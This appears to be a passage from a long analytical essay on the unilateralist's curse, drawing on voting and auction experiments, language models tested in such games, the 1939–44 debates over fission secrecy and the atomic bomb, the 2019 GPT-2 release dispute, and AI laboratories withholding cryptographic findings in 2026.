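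The participant also knows the rule by which the other two voters, both computers, will vote. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and otherwise votes red. The participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls in the jar are red.

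Over more than 40 rounds, 79% of participants who received no feedback failed to adopt the right strategy, as did 50% of those who saw the result of every round. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), gives a failure rate of between 50 and 80 percent, depending on feedback. Many of the unsuccessful participants voted for the colour with more balls in the jar, while others voted for whichever colour the computers were more likely to choose.

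When other participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, only 22% failed. But when those who had succeeded had to advise someone who could not see the votes, 79% gave the wrong advice. They could interpret a disagreement they had seen, but didn't think to ask what a possible one would mean.

Teaching had mixed results. Questions that hinted at the solution made little difference. A written explanation raised the success rate from 28% to 57% among people who had received no feedback, and from 52% to 62% among those who had. In the first round after the explanation, which was identical to its example, 75% voted correctly, but many voted incorrectly once the colours changed places.

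Some earlier experiments seem to show greater sophistication. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found that when a conviction required a unanimous vote, jurors sometimes voted to convict against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics* also found that many people voted as if they had considered when their vote would matter, although they largely failed in one less intuitive version. Esponda and Vespa suggest a different explanation for the jury result, which is that some people may vote to convict just to avoid being the only juror whose vote sets the defendant free.

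### Direct tests of the unilateralist's curse

Reluctance to be the one responsible also matters in experiments on the curse. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, all about cases in which everyone has the same goal but different information. Elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often acted when acting seemed only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Sometimes they held back when acting seemed worthwhile, because they didn't want sole responsibility if it turned out badly. The tendency to act was usually stronger, so groups acted too often. Reluctance to take sole responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

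In one of the games, a prize is hidden in one of two boxes, A or B. The group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private clue and knows how likely it is to be right, from 51% to 100%. Members decide in advance how reliable a clue pointing to B must be for them to insist on B. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of the game, uses simple formulas to approximate people's average thresholds and the optimal ones.

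| Group size | People's threshold, prize of 1 cent | People's threshold, prize of $1 | Optimal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 81% | 97% |

In groups of three, people are about as cautious as they should be, or slightly too cautious when the prize is larger. But they hardly change their threshold as the group grows. If all fifty members of a group used a threshold of 77%, and the prize was in box A, someone would wrongly insist on box B about 93% of the time. With a threshold of 97%, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Kagel and Levin's bidders also bid successfully in small groups but not in larger ones.

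### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Bostrom and colleagues introduced the curse with an example in which each of twenty nations could cool the planet. The closest laboratory counterpart, *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020), tests a different mechanism, proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman. He argued that because solar geoengineering is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. He called this country a "free driver", by analogy with a free rider, who benefits from what others provide.

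Abatayo and colleagues recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions did not mention the climate. In the main version, six teams chose how much to contribute to a shared total over 15 rounds. Two teams preferred a total of 2, two preferred 6 and two preferred 10. A team lost 4 points for each unit it contributed, and every team lost 10 points for each unit by which the total differed from its preferred level.

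A total of 6 would have been best for the group. But a team that wanted 10 could gain by paying 4 points to move the total one unit closer to its target, even though this cost each of the four other teams with lower targets 10 points. The average total was 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 provided 86% of it. Combined earnings were 82% of what they could have been.

In another version of the game, teams could also pay to cancel out others' contributions. The average total fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but combined earnings fell to only 34% of the maximum. Letting teams undo one another's decisions did more damage than the free driver had. Teams spent heavily on opposing one another and could not predict what the others would do. The total was exactly 6 in just 4.4% of rounds, zero or less in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%.

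None of this required anyone to make a mistake. Each team knew what every outcome was worth to itself and to the others, so it had nothing to learn from the others' reluctance. A team that wanted 10 would have wanted it just as much after taking into account that it was the one acting. Adding another country increases the cooling only if that country wants more than all the existing ones, whereas under the unilateralist's curse, adding another actor with the same goal and skill still increases the chance of a large error.

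AI developers could differ in both ways. If one deploys because it overestimates the default risk, it might hold back if it reasoned better about why its rivals are showing restraint. If it deploys because it is more willing than others to gamble with everyone's safety, it is a free driver, and only changing its incentives or what it is allowed to do would help.

### AI models as bidders and players

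Researchers have begun to repeat such experiments with language models in place of people. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models, mostly from 2024, in several kinds of auction and reconstructed human results from published experiments. In auctions where the winner pays her own bid, people's bids miss the theoretical ideal by about 25% when each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. They miss it by about 48% when the object has the same unknown value for everyone, which is the case with a winner's curse.

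Like people, all five models suffered from the curse more severely when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. This included GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that bid almost perfectly when it knew the object's value.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found another tendency that could lead models to overpay. When small reasoning models chose the wrong bid, they leaned towards the largest one available. Sometimes they passed over the option they had ranked best in their own written reasoning.

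Models, like voters, can benefit from help with hypothetical cases. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave models a "payoff tree", which shows the result of a bid in different circumstances. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the models' average error fell from 2.67 to 1.13. The aid also stated that a model's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so better reasoning about hypothetical cases may not explain the whole improvement. The models were given the object's value to them, so the test did not involve a winner's curse.

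More capable models may not apply the theory unless prompted. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional tasks, found that models consistently approached games with hidden information as if they were the only player, although the same models could analyse such games correctly when asked. If a developer asked an AI adviser whether its system was safe enough to deploy, the adviser might therefore not mention the curse unless the developer also asked why nobody else had deployed.

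In another experiment, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had AI agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, in a game that ended as soon as any of them attacked. Having three agents instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. If the agents had decided independently and adding a third had not changed each one's chance of attacking, the increase could have been at most about 15 points, so each agent may also have become slightly more likely to attack. This is a security dilemma, in which each side may strike because it fears that another will. That fear resembles the one behind an emergency deployment, but the agents were not misjudging the value of a step meant to benefit everyone.

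### A single decision with no feedback

Feedback helped many participants in these experiments, and regular bidders had years to learn from their mistakes. A developer may decide only once whether to make an emergency deployment. If it deploys and causes a catastrophe, it learns of its mistake too late, and if it holds back, it may never learn whether deploying would have been safe. Its experience with ordinary products might not help much, just as success in small auctions did not prepare bidders for larger ones.

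The developer's task is easier than the voters' in one respect, because it may be able to see that its rivals have held back instead of having to imagine it. Most people in Esponda and Vespa's game reasoned correctly once they could see the other votes. But they knew exactly what rule the computers casting those votes followed. A rival laboratory might be inactive because it judged deployment too dangerous, because its system was not powerful enough or because it had not yet considered the question. Whether such inaction counts as evidence at all is disputed. A rival that explained why it had decided against deployment would provide much clearer information.

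Lewis and colleagues found that fear of responsibility reduced excessive action when groups were small and stakes were high. Both conditions hold for the leading AI developers, which is some reason for optimism. However, a developer that expects a catastrophe if it does nothing may feel just as responsible for holding back, and could then be much less reluctant to act alone.

The voting experiments suggest that studying the curse in advance would not be enough to prepare a developer. Many participants who had just read the solution failed when the colours changed places, and a real emergency would differ far more from any textbook example. Requiring the developer to obtain other laboratories' judgements before deploying would probably be more reliable. EIEE's *The human factor limits hope of climate fixes*, a press release about the geoengineering study, compares such experiments to wind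 tunnels, in which engineers find an aeroplane's flaws before anyone flies it. Researchers could test rules for emergency deployment in the same way, including on people who believe that waiting will lead to disaster.

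## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1944: a bomb project begun from fear of a German one

The closest historical precedent for an emergency deployment is the atomic bomb. British and American scientists began to develop it because they feared that Germany would have one first, though Germany never came close. In 1939 the scientists had to decide whether to publish results that made a bomb conceivable, and any laboratory could publish on its own. Later they had to decide whether to press for a bomb, which only a government had the means to build.

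### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron strikes its nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a power station or a bomb possible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked secrecy on principle.

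Szilard tried again from New York on 2 February 1939, writing to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of physicists in Paris. He said that it might become necessary to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on this. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

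Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi opposed secrecy but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. When the French report appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each fission released.

At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would go on sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them until they were clearly harmless. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying uranium. Niels Bohr, the Danish pioneer of atomic theory, doubted that a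 bomb was practical but agreed to the plan.

Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot said he would still publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate that each split released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia physicists published their own papers too.

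One refusal was enough because physicists everywhere could read the French paper, which convinced many of them that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, the paper led to officially supported research in both countries.

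### Why the French refused

Almost everyone who could publish was willing to wait, but Joliot and his colleagues were not. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, though they do not seem to have had an unusually favourable view of what publication would do. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and so did Fermi and Bohr, who went along with the plan to wait.

Weart found several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected rivals to publish anyway and take the credit, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that anyone could keep the manuscripts from Germany, where they felt sure scientists already understood the subject's importance. And as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or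 Bohr might have persuaded them.

In the model, the value of a step does not depend on what the other actors do. Here it did, because withholding results in Paris would achieve little unless everyone else also withheld theirs. The secrecy plan failed at least as much from a lack of trust as from a mistaken estimate. A credible promise from the other laboratories might have done more to save it than better judgement about bombs.

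Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. Fermi's senior colleague George Pegram asked him to keep the result secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of.

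That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. Breit expected the papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so authors would still get credit for their discoveries. Germany's rapid advance through France also helped, because it made the danger much harder to dismiss.

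### Rotblat's change of mind

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Warsaw, had also found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he thought of a bomb in February 1939. He tried to put the idea out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction, but he worried that German scientists might not share his scruples. In April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron.

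In August Rotblat went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, who turned out to be too ill to travel. There he asked his former teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. According to Rotblat's recollection, reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the calculations and said he would never do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. War broke out two days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool, and within weeks Germany had overrun Poland.

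Rotblat then decided that Britain ought to work on a bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. The invasion had mainly raised Rotblat's estimate of how much there was to lose if Germany built a bomb. It had taught him a great deal about Germany's army but nothing about its nuclear research.

Two other refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940), they calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a form of the metal that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They admitted that they had no evidence of a German project. They wrote that it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, but also quite possible that nobody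 there had thought of it.

They still recommended starting at once. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best answer to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would be too late. They also urged secrecy, because a rumour might give a German scientist the idea.

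### Did Rotblat start the British project?

Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat as a possible example of the curse. In their account, he kept silent at first, then confided in colleagues when war broke out and "thus unilaterally triggered" Britain's bomb project. Their source is a 1985 essay by Rotblat.

Historians describe more people being involved at the start. Thomson decided in the spring of 1939 to warn the government, months before Rotblat overcame his scruples. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, confirms that Rotblat put the case for a bomb to Chadwick on his return to Liverpool, but also that he had discussed it with Wertenstein before the war. According to Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's part in setting up the MAUD Committee, the British group that studied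 whether a bomb was feasible.

Rotblat's experiments in Liverpool contributed to the project, but Britain would very probably have had one without him. He also could not have started it alone, because he had to convince Chadwick and the government had to pay. "Unilaterally triggered" would better describe what Joliot did.

Rotblat's opinion was not extreme either. Several people in Britain had the same idea, and most of those known to have had it spoke up. A vote among them in 1940 would probably have favoured a bomb project.

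### The feared programme and the real one

The German programme did exist. The government set up a group of scientists known as the Uranium Club, whose members included Harteck and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's greatest physicists. The table compares what the Allies heard and feared with what was happening in Germany. It draws mainly on Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, and Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024).

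| Date | What the Allies heard or feared | What was happening in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Szilard and Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt that Germany has stopped selling uranium from Czech mines | Scientists alert the authorities, and research begins |
| January 1940 | A former director of a Berlin physics institute arrives in America and reports that nuclear experts are constantly visiting it | Universities and institutes study fission |
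| Winter of 1941–42 | Many American scientists believe that Germany is well ahead | A review finds that Germany cannot make bombs in time to affect the war |
| June 1942 | Arthur Compton, head of the American research, warns that German bombs could fall in 1943 | The Uranium Club gives up separating uranium as too difficult in wartime and turns to reactors |
| November 1944 | American investigators conclude that Germany has no bomb | Scientists are still working on reactors |

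Until 1942 neither the United States nor Germany was trying very hard to build a bomb. Houghton cites an estimate that the American government had spent only about $300,000 on fission by November 1941. Heisenberg later put Germany's total spending at about 5 million marks, compared with 200 or 300 million for rockets. In June 1942 Germany decided against a serious attempt, and two months later the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to build the bomb.

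American estimates of Germany's lead ranged from six months to three years, but the Allies were actually ahead. In a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) argues that by mid-1942 the British and Americans understood the physics of a bomb far better than the Germans did. He also agrees with Walker that the German project mattered mainly because of the fear it inspired.

Proof that Germany had no bomb came late in the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and captured German scientists' papers. HistoryNet reports that the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found correspondence with Heisenberg among them. By the end of that month, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, he had determined that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The mission confirmed this when it captured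 Germany's nuclear sites at the end of the war.

### How independent were the fears?

The Allied scientists had formed their opinions from much the same evidence. Many had studied in Germany, admired its science and knew Heisenberg personally. In the summer of 1939 he had toured American universities and turned down every job offer, and many of his hosts concluded that he would work for his country in a war.

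The scientists also passed rumours to one another. According to Houghton, Szilard wrote to Compton on 1 June 1942 that the Germans were said to have achieved a chain reaction. Szilard had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. Six weeks later Compton wrote to a colleague that "apparently reliable information" showed the Germans had succeeded. In fact, the Germans never achieved a chain reaction. If Compton was relying on the same rumour, it had become more credible without anyone learning anything new.

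The Americans' own progress in early 1942 also frightened them, because they reasoned that the Germans could do anything they could do. Scientists who judge their rivals by their own progress will fear them most just as their own project becomes feasible. When Rotblat reached the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944, he also judged the Germans by the American project, but he drew the opposite conclusion. The bomb required an enormous effort even with America's resources, so he realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it.

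The scientists had so much in common that they would have gained little by averaging their opinions. Evidence from inside Germany would have been more useful, but the American government did not organise a serious search for it until 1943.

Some evidence may have been available earlier. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, says the British knew by the summer of 1942 that a captured Norwegian plant was sending heavy water to only two addresses in Germany, at least one of them purely academic. The article argues that this revealed a small, experimental programme and that sharing the news could have changed history. That is doubtful, because American research was also still confined to small laboratories, and anyone applying the same test to it would have concluded that no American bomb was coming.

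### Were the most frightened people the first to act?

The history does match the model in one respect, since the people who pressed hardest for action were among the most pessimistic about Germany. The official American account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, credits the early efforts to restrict publication and win government support largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard. Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat were also foreigners with strong reasons to fear Hitler.

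But in the model everyone judges equally well, so an extreme opinion probably reflects a large error. The refugees knew Germany's regime and its scientists better than most of their American colleagues did, which may partly explain why their fear was stronger.

Roosevelt responded to Szilard and Einstein by appointing a committee, which did very little. The large American effort began only after more cautious scientists and officials came to agree that a bomb was feasible and urgent.

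In 1939, before Szilard's fear led him to favour a bomb, it led him to want the results kept secret. Those who thought a bomb remote saw less reason for secrecy. The French publication then prompted Harteck, Groth and Joos to write to the German government, and news of German research alarmed the Allies. As in the ten-laboratory case, the people who were less worried helped create the danger that the most worried responded to.

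### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat's reasons for building a bomb disappeared during 1944. He recalled that in March General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Bohr, who was also at Los Alamos, told Rotblat he feared an arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned towards the end of the year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

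*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay, also describes why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He wrote that most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. His memories may be selective after forty years, and his biographer, Brown, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests. For example, security officers had accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, although they later conceded that their file on him was worthless.

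One person's change of mind could not stop the project, even though fear of Germany had been many scientists' main motive for joining it.

### A bad decision or an unlucky one?

Preston (2017) calls the Allies' belief in a German bomb project a mistaken assumption based on incomplete information. Houghton agrees that the fear looks irrational in hindsight but considers it reasonable for the summer of 1942. Germany had discovered fission, and it controlled uranium mines, excellent laboratories and the only working heavy-water plant in Europe.

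A reasonable estimate can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose the expected harm from building a bomb is a tenth of the harm from facing a German bomb without one, and that having a bomb would completely remove the danger from a German one. A bomb is then worth building if the chance of a German bomb is above 10%. A government that correctly puts the chance at 20% should build one, even though four times out of five it will find that Germany had no bomb.

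The absence of a German bomb does not show that Frisch and Peierls gave bad advice in 1940. They said that a German bomb was possible, not that it was likely, and that waiting for proof would be too dangerous. Reed believes the chance of one was always remote, but Frisch and Peierls could not have foreseen that German physicists would misjudge carbon as a moderator, or that the German review of 1941–42 would find a bomb impossible in time for the war.

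Some of the later estimates are harder to defend because they went well beyond the evidence. Compton warned that bombs could fall in 1943, assuming that Germany knew everything the Americans knew and had acted on it a year sooner. Several scientists in Chicago sent their families to the countryside because they expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on the city at Christmas 1942. A more modest estimate might still have justified the project.

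The calculation also depends on the harm one's own bomb might do. If building one were half as bad as facing a German bomb unarmed, a 20% chance of a German bomb would no longer justify building one. Frisch and Peierls noted that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, and Rotblat had thought of it purely as a deterrent. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the likelihood that America would use the bomb offensively. Too much fear of others and too much trust in one's own side are also the errors that lead a laboratory to deploy in the ten-laboratory case. The second error was arguably less excusable, because Rotblat and his colleagues could learn far more about their own governments than about Germany.

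Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether Rotblat's decision was a mistake. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

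## The copying of GPT-2 in 2019: one developer holds back, another releases

On 14 February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data.

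OpenAI did not expect holding the model back to stop others for long. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish it. But it thought the delay would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Many researchers were sure that OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full model. The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard described academic reaction as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He reported that critics said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the company on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

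### A student changes his mind

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. On 6 June, Leahy (2019) announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2. The project took him about 200 hours. It cost him only €600 to €800 because Google let him use its computers through a programme for researchers. He said he would release the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

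A week later Leahy decided not to release his copy of GPT-2. He explained the decision in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, and thanked everyone who had discussed it with him. OpenAI had helped him test his copy, which was much weaker than the original. On a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the text of Wikipedia articles, his scored 44 and OpenAI's scored 19. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

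Leahy believed he had found the faults that held his model back and that they were easy to fix, so someone else could use it as a shortcut to a stronger one. He also wrote that his main arguments did not depend on the model's strength, and that releasing it would undermine his message either way. He seems to have been weighing the example he would set as well as the damage the model could do. A developer who reasons this way places a lower value on any release, even of an almost harmless model.

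Leahy was able to change his mind because he had announced his plan in advance. If he had published the model on 6 June, OpenAI's tests and other people's arguments would have come too late. He admitted that he had acted rashly and had made beginner's mistakes in measuring his model's quality.

### Two more students release a copy

In May OpenAI had released a version with 355 million parameters, partly because many others could already train one as good. In August it released one with 774 million. OpenAI said then that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Some developers had deliberately followed its example. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, decided not to release a large version. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of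 their own model, Grover.

Later in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could replicate GPT-2, an overwhelming number of other people could too. They also argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models, so a public copy would help defenders.

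The training used about $50,000 worth of computing from the same Google programme that had supplied Leahy. The students adapted Grover's code, so the Grover team had made it easier for others to build a large model even though it had withheld its own largest one. The students' copy performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they reported.

### Why persuading Leahy was not enough

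In February OpenAI alone had the full model. By August a release depended on the separate decisions of several companies, universities and students. If ten groups each had a 16% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, persuading one of them to hold back would lower the probability of a release only from 82% to 79%. Persuading six would lower it to 50%.

The Brown team treated the large number of groups able to copy GPT-2 as a reason to release, because releasing does little extra harm if somebody else is going to publish anyway. Joliot had reasoned in much the same way about his rivals in 1939. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, however, a larger number of capable actors is a reason to demand stronger evidence before acting. Neither argument is mistaken, and which one matters more depends on whether the others intend to publish.

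As of OpenAI's August report, none of them had released a full-size copy. This was some evidence against the team's expectation, and perhaps against the release, but it was not strong, because a company may withhold a model simply to protect its business. Hugging Face's restraint was better evidence because the company had publicly discussed the ethics of its decision.

The argument about detection did not depend on what rivals would do. But OpenAI was already sharing the full model with selected research partners, including one studying how to detect its output. A public release would help researchers outside those partnerships, as well as anyone trying to evade detection. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much wider access would add, which is harder to answer than whether detection research is useful.

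Communication was also poor. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors, without success. They wanted technical details, not advice on whether to release, but a reply might have started the kind of discussion that Leahy had. OpenAI found it difficult to talk to other developers about unreleased work, because these conversations required candour about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

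### What happened to the feared misuse

OpenAI released the original on 5 November, announcing it in a post titled *GPT-2* (2019). Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete its plan as a test case for future releases. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI's partners had shown that misuse was possible. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model, since doing so seemed to add little danger. Its detector recognised about 95% of the model's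 output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

The Brown release therefore probably did little harm and may have done some good. The students also published the dataset they had built, which was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). If the benefits outweighed the harm, the case was a unilateralist situation but not an example of the curse. However, the evidence of little harm is limited, because people don't recognise successful fake text as fake.

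In May 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described software that could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's original announcement, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes. Clark wrote that someone can be right about a future danger and still be unlikely to predict when it will arrive. He considered this a big problem when people use imagined risks to justify present policy. A developer considering an emergency deployment would face the same problem, because its case for deploying depends on a catastrophe arriving before safer options become available.

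Although Leahy held back with GPT-2, he co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a group that initially aimed to replicate OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, according to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*.

### Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

AI laboratories later withheld findings far more dangerous than GPT-2. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

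Anthropic does not keep all such research secret. In July it had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to withhold findings based on whether an attacker could do damage with them.

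In 2026, restraint also extended to the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about their unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did, but Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cites a Reuters report that all three had. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, also citing Reuters, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

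Unlike GPT-2's developers, the companies could all talk to the NSA. A company could report a sensitive finding to the agency without first revealing it to a competitor, and the agency could ask every company it knew about to stop. In 2019 OpenAI had to find the other developers itself and persuade them one at a time.

The companies also had less to disagree about. Publishing a practical way to break widely used encryption would plainly be harmful, and the companies rely on encryption themselves. The harms and benefits of releasing GPT-2 were nearly balanced, so honest developers could easily reach different conclusions. Developers might likewise disagree about whether an emergency deployment would prevent a catastrophe or cause one, though far more would be at stake.

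### How long restraint can last

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) warns that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. But the companies' statement that two of them found weaknesses separately supports her warning, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

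Chinese models may add to the number of capable actors. They helped researchers in Finland and China find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). This makes a lasting American monopoly less likely, though it does not show that those models could find what the American companies found.

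A finding is less likely to stay secret when more groups are able to publish it. If each group independently has a 1% chance of publishing it in any month, the probability that N groups all stay silent for t months is 0.99^(N × t).

| Groups able to publish | Secret lasts six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 48% |
| 10 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 30 | 16% | 3% | Below 1% |

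The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the number of groups would probably grow during those two years. Theft could also expose the research without any laboratory deciding to publish. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal it.

Even official warnings can reveal part of a secret. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography sooner. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the agency's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on a widely used form of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves. He may be wrong, but a correct guess would tell other researchers where to look.

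If someone failed to hold back, it would also be harder to notice than in 2019, when everyone could see that the Brown students had released their model. A foreign intelligence service that discovered one of the weaknesses would have good reason to keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages. It would be acting out of self-interest rather than a mistaken view of the common good.

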